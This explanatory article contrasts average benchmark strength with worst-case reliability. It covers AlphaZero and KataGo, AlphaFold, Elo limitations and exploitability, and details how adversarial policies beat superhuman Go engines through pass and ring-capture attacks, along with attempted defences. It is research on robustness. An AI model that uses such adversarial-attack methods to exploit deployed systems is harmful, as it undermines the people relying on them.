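# Average strength and worst-case reliability in superhuman game engines and protein structure predictors

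## What do win rates and benchmark scores leave unmeasured?

Chess and Go engines have surpassed every human player, and programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence have come close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments. Developers report this strength as an average, such as a share of games won, a rating, or a typical error over a set of test cases. These averages don't measure worst-case reliability, which is how badly a system does on the input that suits it least. A program can have an excellent average and a terrible worst case. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to defeat a superhuman Go engine, even though they lose to human amateurs. Protein models with high benchmark scores can also go wrong when a researcher deliberately mutates the input.

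### How a game engine works

Strong Go engines follow a design that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out for AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. It has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each legal move, along with one number *v* that estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search looks ahead. It runs many short simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step down a line it follows the move *c* with the highest value of

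V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(visits to all moves at this point) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions found after *c*, P(c) is the network's probability for *c*, and N(c) is the number of times the search has tried *c*. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) uses the constant 1.1 for KataGo, an open-source Go engine. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the rest is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. When a line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the engine adds it, runs the network on it and updates the averages for the positions that led to it. The number of positions the search examines per move, called visits, serves as a measure of thinking time.

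The engine trains only on games against itself, starting with random moves, and needs no human games. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves the search chose and its predicted result, *v*, closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better training targets.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches at one minute per move. It lost no games to the chess champion Stockfish and eight to the shogi champion Elmo, and it won 60 against an earlier DeepMind Go program. KataGo reached a comparable level in Go with far less computing, in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Volunteers have continued its training since 2020, and the project's training page lists more than 106 million training games. In late summer 2026 the project switched to transformer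 networks. Search adds a great deal to the network's strength. Wang and colleagues estimated that the best KataGo network of 2022 plays like one of Europe's top 100 players without search, and is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the superhuman threshold at only 64 visits for a network from the end of 2023.

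Playing strength is usually measured with Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. On the common scale, A's expected score against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Ratings are relative, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction. The paper could fix the scale for the board game Hex only because a perfect player exists for small boards and could be assigned a rating of zero.

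### How a structure predictor works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts this shape from the protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. The alignment provides evolutionary evidence about the shape, because two residues that tend to change together are often in contact. The network alternately refines a table of the aligned sequences and a table of every pair of residues. It then starts all residues at a single point and moves and rotates each into place. It outputs the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen.

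AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, which means that it places a protein and its binding partners together. Its inputs can include DNA, RNA, chemical modifications and small molecules such as drugs, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024). The model starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the noise step by step, so each run can give a different answer. The public server generates five predictions per random seed and displays the top-ranked one, according to *Analysing protein complexes in plant science*. Abramson and colleagues note that denoising produces sharp local geometry even where the network is uncertain about the positions, so a wrong structure can still look chemically plausible.

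RMSD and TM-score both measure how closely a predicted structure matches an experimental one. RMSD (root-mean-square deviation) is the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms when one structure is laid over the other. It is measured in ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide), and a lower value means a closer match. TM-score is the average of 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²) over all residues, where *d* is a residue's distance from its correct position and d₀ is a scale that depends on the protein's length. A TM-score of 1 is a perfect match. According to *Ranking near-native candidate protein structures via random forest classification*, scores above 0.5 indicate very similar folds, and unrelated proteins score about 0.17.

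How much a large local error affects a model's score depends on the measure. If a model places 95 residues of a 100-residue protein exactly right and the other five 30 Å from their correct positions, the RMSD is 6.7 Å, which looks poor, but the TM-score is 0.95, which looks excellent. Jumper and colleagues' headline figure is the RMSD over the best-fitting 95% of residues, which here is zero. If the five misplaced residues form the pocket where a drug binds, the prediction is useless to a chemist working on that drug.

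At CASP14, a blind assessment in 2020 on recently solved structures, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error over 87 protein domains was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. That was a large advance. But the error calculation discards the worst 5% of each structure, and the median would not change if the worse half of the 87 predictions became much worse.

These systems also output a confidence score, which estimates how likely they are to be right. In a Go engine, the score is the win probability from *v*. In AlphaFold, it is pLDDT, which rates each residue from 0 to 100 by how well the prediction should agree with an experiment, as *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* explains. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a chain's pLDDT and its true accuracy over 10,795 protein chains, but this too describes average performance.

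### Average case, worst case, exploitability

Write u(x) for the score that a system gets on input *x*. In a game, *x* is the opponent. Then

average-case performance = E over x drawn from D of u(x)

worst-case performance = minimum over x in S of u(x)

Average strength is an expectation over a distribution D, and worst-case reliability is a minimum over a set S. Each is meaningful only once its D or S is specified. In AlphaZero's match with Stockfish, D was very narrow, covering one opponent on one hardware setting at one minute per move. For AlphaFold 2, D was the proteins whose structures laboratories had recently solved, which excludes those that experimental methods can't solve. The minimum doesn't depend on how likely each input is, so an input that turns up once in a trillion draws can determine the worst case while having practically no effect on the average.

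Game theory has a precise version of the worst case. Let v(π, σ) be the expected result of a player π against an opponent σ. The best response b(π) is the opponent that holds π to the lowest result. The game value v* is what a perfect player secures against anyone. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure the player's shortfall as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

and exploitability is this shortfall averaged over the seats that a player can occupy. A perfect player has exploitability zero.

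Timbers and colleagues give an example of how far exploitability and match results can diverge. They used A2C, a standard learning method, to train an agent on Leduc poker, a toy version of poker small enough for exact calculation. The agent lost a moderate 0.72 per game against a near-perfect program, but against its best response it lost 4.78 summed over both seats. A player who picks every action at random loses 4.74 by the same measure, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play, which could not be seen from its head-to-head score.

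Calculating exactly how much the best possible opponent would win against a program is barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, with about 10^170. In Go, researchers can instead train an opponent and measure how much it wins. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound, because if some opponent beats the engine 97% of the time, the best possible opponent does at least as well. A failed attempt to find a winning opponent doesn't limit how much a better attempt would win.

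Exploitability can also fail to separate strong programs from weak ones in games like chess. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability because each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes.

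### A losing position that comes up once in a million games

An average win rate reveals little about rare failures. A hypothetical program could win 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and still lose every time it reaches one type of position, if that position arises only once in a million games of ordinary play.

Over a million games, the program loses 1,000, one of them because of the bad position. Repairing the flaw completely would raise the win rate from 99.9% to 99.9001%. A 99.9% score is an Elo lead of about 1,200 points, and the repair would add 0.17 of a point. The KataGo project estimates that doubling an engine's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 points. A developer who prioritized improvements by rating gained would never get to this repair.

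Comparing win rates would not find the flaw either. Telling the repaired program from the flawed one by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection) takes about 16 billion games with each version. Reading the lost games takes much less work, but the reader has to notice a pattern that appears in one loss in a thousand. In a match of 100 games, like the ones AlphaZero played, the position has a one in ten thousand chance of appearing at all.

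Now suppose that an opponent learns about the position and can steer the game there. Nothing about the program has changed. Only the frequency of the position has:

| Share of games that reach the bad position | Program's win rate |
|---|---|
| one in a million | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 99% | 1.0% |

The once-in-a-million figure applied to ordinary opponents, who had no reason to seek out such positions. An opponent makes half the moves and so has a large influence on which positions come up. If this game is Go with the usual 7.5 points of compensation for the second player, no game ends in a draw, and under perfect play one colour always wins. A perfect player who takes each colour equally often therefore averages at least 0.5. The steered program gets 0.01, so its exploitability is at least 0.49 out of a possible 0.5.

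Self-play offers less protection against rare errors than it seems to. In a training run of 106 million games, as long as KataGo's, a position that arises once in a million games would have come up about 106 times, with the engine playing both sides. If its network misjudges the position, it does so for both players, so neither has a reason to play toward it.

Protein benchmarks hide rare failures in the same way. Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–ligand complexes (a ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein), and reported the percentage in which the predicted ligand position was within an RMSD of 2 Å of the true one. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of complex, which makes up one in every thousand that laboratories solve. A random set of 428 has a 65% chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains one, that failure lowers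 the score by less than a quarter of a percentage point, whether the ligand is 2.1 Å out or on the wrong side of the protein.

### Three things people call the worst case

Writers use "worst case" to mean the worst result over different sets of cases, often without saying which set, and a system can do well on one set and badly on another.

The widest S contains every possible input. For a Go engine, that means every legal opponent, including a perfect one. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, define perfect play as an optimal move from every legal position, and no Go engine is close to being shown to do this on a full board. Wang and colleagues accept from the start that the engine they target must have weak spots, because optimal play in Go is out of reach. Every Go engine therefore has poor worst-case reliability in this sense, and no experiment is needed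 to show it. For proteins, there is the further problem that most inputs have no known right answer. There are about 10^130 possible sequences of 100 residues, and by 2021 experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 proteins of any length.

A more useful S contains the inputs that an adversary with a limited budget can find. Wang and colleagues let their attacker run the target's network on any position but not see its weights, and it could win only by making legal moves. Tseng and colleagues call a Go engine robust if an attacker needs a great deal of computation to train a program that beats it. Timbers and colleagues similarly consider how difficult an exploit is to learn, and this criterion separates the strong chess program from the one that resigns. Tseng and colleagues' two other criteria are that the engine makes no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and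 that extra search during play helps it overcome its weaknesses. A claim of robustness against a limited attacker applies only to the stated budget, since a defence that holds against a week of attack on one machine may fall to a month on a hundred.

A structure predictor has no opponent, but a search over its predictions can pick out its errors as an adversary would, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a drug-design program screens a million candidate molecules and keeps the ones with the highest predicted scores. It will keep some that bind well and some that score well because the predictor errs in their favour.

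In the remaining sense, S is the set of inputs that will turn up over very many ordinary uses, and the concern is a rare bad input that arises without anyone searching for it. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With *p* at one in a million, that is 0.1% after a thousand uses, 63% after a million, and near certainty after a hundred million, when the expected number of failures is 100. Enough ordinary testing would eventually reveal these failures, because they come from the same distribution as the successes, but no amount of it samples from the distribution an adversary chooses.

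The made-up program in the table is a good purchase for someone who wants a practice partner, but a poor one for someone who bets money on each game against strangers.

### Why one number cannot rank players who beat each other in a circle

Elo rates every player on a single scale, and its formula assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, then A must beat C at nine to one. Real results don't always follow this rule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings that fit the first two results predict that A beats C only 57% of the time. The single scale fails here even though the results contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

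Ratings mislead more when players beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs play equally often, the players finish with equal ratings, which wrongly predict an even contest for every pairing. If A plays B and B plays C but A never plays C, the ratings settle at about +191, 0 and −191. These make A a nine-to-one favourite over C, even though C beats A 75% of the time. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the system always has one set of ratings to settle on, even when its assumptions are false. In such cases the ratings depend on who plays whom, which a reader can't detect from the ratings alone.

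*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites circular patterns of wins in the video games Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess records. Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work by Czarnecki and others, who held that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so comparisons among very strong programs should mostly be consistent. But Wang and colleagues built an adversary that forms a cycle with a superhuman program. KataGo beats human professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the adversary. No single rating can place the adversary both above KataGo and below those amateurs.

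Evaluators know about the problem and take precautions. The KataGo project rates each new network against a variety of earlier ones "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", and warns that its ratings may be mildly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, ranked their programs with voting-style methods that do not assume a single scale of strength. They also kept replacing the opponents used in development, reasoning that a fixed opponent rewards programs for exploiting its quirks. Both precautions address rock-paper-scissors cycles among the players in the pool, but Wang and colleagues' adversary does not play in KataGo's rating games, so a network's weakness to it does not lower that network's rating.

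## How can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a single fixed opponent until the adversary found positions that the opponent misjudges. The first version of their paper, from late 2022, described an attack that relied on the scoring rules. A later version added an attack that wins by capturing stones. One member of the team then learned to carry out this second attack by hand.

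### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group is dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture.

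A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side scores its stones plus the empty points that only its stones surround, and White gets some extra points for moving second (6.5 in Wang and colleagues' games). Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer play, players skip that step, so every stone still on the board counts, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody.

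Wang and colleagues' project grew out of a position that one of them, Michael Dennis, helped to devise. Black has several disconnected columns of stones next to a large White group. If White plays between two columns, Black must join them at once, and otherwise Black may join any two. A player who always follows this rule captures the White group and wins. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. No ordinary game would reach such a position, so the team wanted an opponent that could start from an empty board and use only legal moves to reach a position that KataGo misjudges.

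### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. Because the copy didn't learn from its losses, a trick that worked once would keep working. They trained the adversary only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

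The search also had to change. An ordinary engine searches as if its opponent picks moves the same way it does, which is true in self-play. An adversary that searched this way would plan for an opponent as weak as itself. In Wang and colleagues' version, whenever a simulated line reaches the victim's turn, the search runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a move from the output probabilities. On the adversary's turns, the search uses the usual formula, but it averages V(c) only over finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, the kind its network has trained on.

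This model of KataGo omits the search that the real program runs before each move. Wang and colleagues tried a variant that runs KataGo's whole search at every simulated turn, which multiplies the computation by the victim's visit count. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, each move takes up to 2.5 million network evaluations. They trained with the version that omits the search. That adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, including five in which it had reached a winning position. Given enough simulated visits, the variant that includes the search found the winning move in all five.

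The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position. It started from random weights because the attacker could not copy KataGo's. A random player loses practically every game to a strong one, which gives it little to learn from. The team reused KataGo's training method, which reduces this problem by also training the network to predict things such as who will own each point at the end, so it can learn even from lost games.

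The team also raised the difficulty in stages. For the cyclic attack, they started with an early KataGo network that played without search and moved up through ten later networks to the strongest. They then increased that network's visits in steps to 131,072. The adversary advanced when it won more than half its games at a stage, or more than three quarters once the victim used search.

### The pass attack

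The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day's work by a V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search.

The adversary builds a territory in one corner and scatters stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. A human would say that KataGo is winning easily. KataGo then passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The adversary scores its corner, but KataGo gets nothing for the large area with the stray stones in it, because the rules used in these games remove stray stones only from areas that the opponent could not invade even with unlimited free moves. KataGo could have won by playing on until its area was that secure. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it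 did not pass.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, disputed that the adversary had beaten KataGo. They argued that people normally apply the Tromp-Taylor count only after capturing all the dead stones, and that the adversary had lost on a realistic judgement of the final boards. Others suggested that KataGo had passed early because it was imitating human manners.

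Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo has optional features for human-style play and that they had switched these off. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, and its developer estimated that rules of this kind made up between a few per cent and 20% of its training games. KataGo therefore lost under rules that it had trained on and was using, which answers the objection that the rules were mismatched. The pass attack still isn't good evidence about KataGo's judgement of a fight, because the loss depends entirely on when the game ended. The attack also fails once KataGo searches a little. Even when the adversary used the more compute-intensive model of KataGo's thinking, its win rate fell from 88% when KataGo used 8 visits to 8% at 16, and at 32 it could not win.

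Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its only remaining moves lay inside its own secure territory. The pass attack lost every game against the patched program, which was about as strong as the original. But the patch also kept KataGo from passing in standoffs where whoever plays first loses stones, and another of the team's adversaries learned to win by setting these up.

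### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced an adversary that wins by capturing. In one typical game that Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary played White and opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary placed four stones in a small square in one quarter of the board, a group that any strong player would call dead. KataGo's stones enclosed it.

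From move 74, the adversary began to surround KataGo's enclosing stones, which now formed a ring with White stones inside it and more White stones closing in from outside. For more than a hundred moves, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves. The team's Go expert thought someone who had played for a few months might find them, but KataGo played elsewhere. Move 189 closed the last way out, and KataGo had no chance of recovery in the remaining 109 moves.

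*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes six sample games in which the adversary beat KataGo playing without search by 106.5 to 137.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the ring, so it loses heavily if the ring survives. It lost two sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary wins only on boards of 12 × 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it can build a ring.

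| KataGo's visits per move | Patched against the pass attack | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | no | 50 | 72% |

The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in those games, which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, and the adversary used only 600 visits.

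Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, at most 14% of the 15,881 or more used to train KataGo. An earlier version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so a dangerous attack would have needed much less. The adversary trained on about one million games, under 2% of KataGo's 57 million. Most of its computing went into running a victim that searches for a long time before each move.

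About 220 million steps into its training, the adversary was beating strong KataGo networks that played without search by leaving them with a huge group short of liberties. At the same stage, its results against a much weaker, early KataGo network got worse. The team's Go expert attributed this to the weak network's habit of making unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save the big group. The adversary came to rely mainly on the ring at around 270 million steps, and it began to win consistently against KataGo with search only near 500 million.

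### What a 97% score would mean on the Elo scale

Under the Elo formula, an expected score of *s* corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)), so the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo at 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 512 visits would rate about 4,500 on a scale where the best human of 2022 stood at 3,845. KataGo is stronger at 4,096 visits, so the adversary would rate above 5,100, and the best human could expect to beat the adversary in roughly one game out of 1,500.

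One of Wang's co-authors, a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team then put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and was ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level (kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, followed by dan ranks for strong players).

The adversary had one disadvantage in these games, because its search assumed that the human would respond as KataGo would. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would help much. They expect the attack, which transfers poorly even between KataGo's own networks, to work even less well against people.

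### Why a long search did not help

An engine with unlimited search would evaluate every line correctly, but ten million visits were not enough. Lan and colleagues point out that search becomes drastically less efficient when the network gives the right move almost no probability. KataGo's network also rates the ring as safe, so the positions the search reaches look fine until the capture is only a few moves away.

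For each lost game, Wang and colleagues found KataGo's last chance to save itself and counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games that an earlier adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits. The final adversary had trained against deeper search, and its traps took more moves to close.

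More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. Researchers took ten positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits and reran it on each. At 500,000 visits, it preferred a winning move in eight. They also took five positions from games it had lost at a million visits and reran it with a billion, and it chose a losing move in all five. The samples are small, and because the positions all came from lost games, they are harder than typical cyclic positions. Still, a billion visits is about a hundred times what computer tournaments use, so an operator can't count on more hardware to prevent these losses.

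### Other programs, and people

Wang and colleagues next ran the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. These rates are far below its 97% against KataGo, but they are still surprisingly high for an adversary that plays like a novice. By the Elo formula, a 6.1% score puts a player only about 475 points behind its opponent, and even the best humans almost never beat Leela Zero.

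Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, provided clearer evidence that the programs share a flaw. He studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program run by someone outside the team and at that time the strongest bot on the server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He even beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat any opponent.

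In his attack, he set up a small group for the program to surround, then surrounded the program's surrounding stones and made their capture certain before the program defended them. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* similarly advises anyone trying the attack to start filling the liberties of the program's ring even if a count suggests that the race is lost, because the program will often play a slack move somewhere else. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) also lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt among the programs with a similar weakness.

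The programs are still superhuman if measured by their records against opponents who don't know the trick. But a person who knows it, and plays well enough to hold the rest of the board, can beat them repeatedly.

### Why the network misjudges a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. Most of its layers are convolutions, which combine information at each point only with information from nearby points. To count a long group's liberties, the network therefore has to pass counts along the stones, layer by layer. This works in a group shaped like a line or a tree, because the counts arriving from the left describe only stones to the left. In a ring, the counts travel all the way round and come back. If they go round twice, a ring with six liberties appears to have twelve, and a group close to capture looks safe.

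This explanation can't be quite complete. KataGo also has layers that pool information from the whole board, and a hand-written algorithm supplies it with liberty counts. For double counting to cause the losses, the network would have to rely on its own count despite having both.

In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu described a different rule of thumb that fails for rings. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. The stones around such an eye normally depend on it for their connection, so the opponent can threaten one part and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring, the stones are also connected the long way round, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and it confuses people at first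 too. Wu thought a person usually understands it soon after hearing it explained, while a network extrapolates from ordinary groups. He also said that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this error.

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo. They compared positions containing a ring of stones with copies in which they had changed one or two stones to break the ring. The changes moved the score by no more than a point and didn't affect the best move or the fate of any group. In two of the pairs, many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently.

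The team then compared activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each channel holds one number for every point on the board) differed across the whole board between the ring and the broken ring. No earlier layer had a comparable difference. The same channels changed in a KataGo network that had since trained on ring positions. The difference disappeared in a pair where the ring was already broken and the team moved an irrelevant stone.

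The boards differed so little otherwise that the ring itself must trigger the error. The study provides less evidence about how it does so. Double-counted liberties and misread eyes could both leave such a trace, and the networks trained on rings began to diverge from the others several layers before layer 26, so that layer may only be where the error becomes visible.

The other proposed cause is the training data. Large rings are very rare in ordinary games, so an engine can rely on a shortcut that fails only on them and lose very few self-play games. In December 2022 the KataGo project began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions that Wu had picked by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary was winning only 5.9% of its games against a new KataGo network playing without search, though *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that new adversaries got past this and later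 defences. Such a large improvement from so small a share of games suggests that the network had lacked data and could learn at least the common cases.

The two explanations are compatible. Scarce data would explain why the error survived so much training, and a local rule for judging groups would explain why it concerns rings. The error may not depend on convolutions. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same team later built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and found it vulnerable too.

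Go programs had shown related weaknesses before. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the group escapes. Neural networks are bad at predicting how ladders will turn out, so Wu wrote a routine that works them out and passes the result to KataGo's network. This kind of fix is only possible for known flaws. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues could find, no one had exploited its weakness with rings before.

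### Two stones that should not matter

At about the same time, Lan and colleagues found errors that don't require a ring. They took positions from real games and added one or two meaningless stones, which affect the result about as much as passing would. A good player should ignore these stones. Lan and colleagues then checked whether a program that had judged the original position correctly also judged the new one correctly.

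The attack used KataGo at 800 simulations per move (a simulation is roughly a visit) as a referee to judge what was correct. To help the referee with the altered position, the attack made it consider the move it had preferred in the original. An altered position counted as equivalent if the referee's win probability changed by no more than 0.1. The attack succeeded if the target program's estimate of its win probability was wrong by at least 0.5, or if its preferred move lost at least that much win probability.

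An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions, too many for a slow referee to evaluate. Lan and colleagues discarded more than 99% of them without running the referee on them. In their test, V is the referee's win probability, v is the target's, s is the original position and s′ is the altered one. If v(s′) is at least 0.5 away from V(s′), and V(s′) is within 0.1 of V(s), then v(s′) must be at least 0.4 away from V(s). The referee has already computed V(s), so checking this last condition requires running only the fast target network on each new position.

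Without search, KataGo's network chose a losing move at some point in 92% of 99 games when two stones were added to the board. In a test of only 19 games with 50 simulations, the attack on the chosen move worked in 13 games (68%) and the attack on the win estimate in 11 (58%). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo of that period became superhuman at roughly 128 simulations, well above the 50 used here.

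Lan and colleagues had three amateurs check a random sample of 100 examples. With little thought, the amateurs could confirm that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. When the target was a network without search, they could always see that its new move was a losing one. When the target used search, they could see this in only 70% of cases, because the blunders that remain after search are subtler.

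Wang and colleagues objected that KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the board, so a stone added on its behalf appears in that input as a pointless move it has just chosen. An attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would also have easier ways to win. One of Lan and colleagues' own experiments partly supports the objection. When they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the same moves, so that the added stones no longer always came last, the success rate of the one-stone attack on KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58%. Some of the errors therefore came from the false history. Many remained, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a real game into any of them.

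They also compared four programs. KataGo, the strongest, ranked third in how well its win estimates held up, behind Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, although it beat Leela Zero in over 99% of games at equal search. The stronger programs' move choices did hold up better. ELF OpenGo and CGI were equally strong, but the search for a position where the win estimate failed had to try an average of about 11,000 positions against ELF OpenGo and only 40 against CGI.

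## Can a Go program's weakness be trained away?

Novices can learn from a short explanation to defend against the ring attack by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues tried to train strong Go programs to do the same. Go looked like a favourable case because the programs already play far better than any person, an opponent can attack them only through legal moves, and playing well doesn't inherently conflict with being hard to exploit.

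"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" tested three defences: adding ring positions to the training games, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. All three defended programs beat the original adversary in nearly every game. But at some level of search, each lost most of its games to an adversary that had trained against it. An attack developed or retrained against the defended system is called an adaptive attack.

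### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues give exact definitions of the three criteria by which they judge a Go program robust.

A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not improve on its play by taking over. In this hypothetical test, an observer who knows everything about the game picks a moment and asks the person to choose the next moves. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer picks the moment because a person without hindsight wouldn't know when to step in. The word "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners waste moves by rushing to capture stones that are already dead, which can happen to block an adversary. They lose this accidental protection as they improve. The standard applies to a stated set of opponents, such as all those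 an attacker could train on a reasonable budget. None of the programs in the study meets it, because an amateur can find the right defence against these attacks almost every time.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program π that uses a fixed amount of computing per move, the robustness at level *p* is

C_p(π) = min over T of the computing that T needs to produce an adversary that beats π in at least 1 − p of games

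Here T ranges over training methods, and the adversary may use no more computing per move than π does. An experiment gives only an upper limit on C_p, because another method may need less computing. If an adversary wins 91% of its games after using 6% as much computing as its victim's training took, the victim's robustness at the 9% level is at most 6% of its own training compute. At the 50% level, robustness can never exceed the victim's training compute, since a second copy of the program would win half the games. An attacker who has the program's weights can make that copy without any training. Tseng and colleagues' attackers did not use the victim's weights, even though KataGo's are public, so the results apply most directly to systems whose owners keep the weights private.

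Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. If a program needs more search to overcome an adversary than to overcome its own copy, searching more is a poor remedy for the weakness the adversary exploits.

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

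The KataGo project itself built the first defence by starting some self-play games from ring positions. Wu picked the first positions by hand, and the project added others as online players found new arrangements. The share of self-play games that started from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent, and the original adversary could no longer beat the resulting networks.

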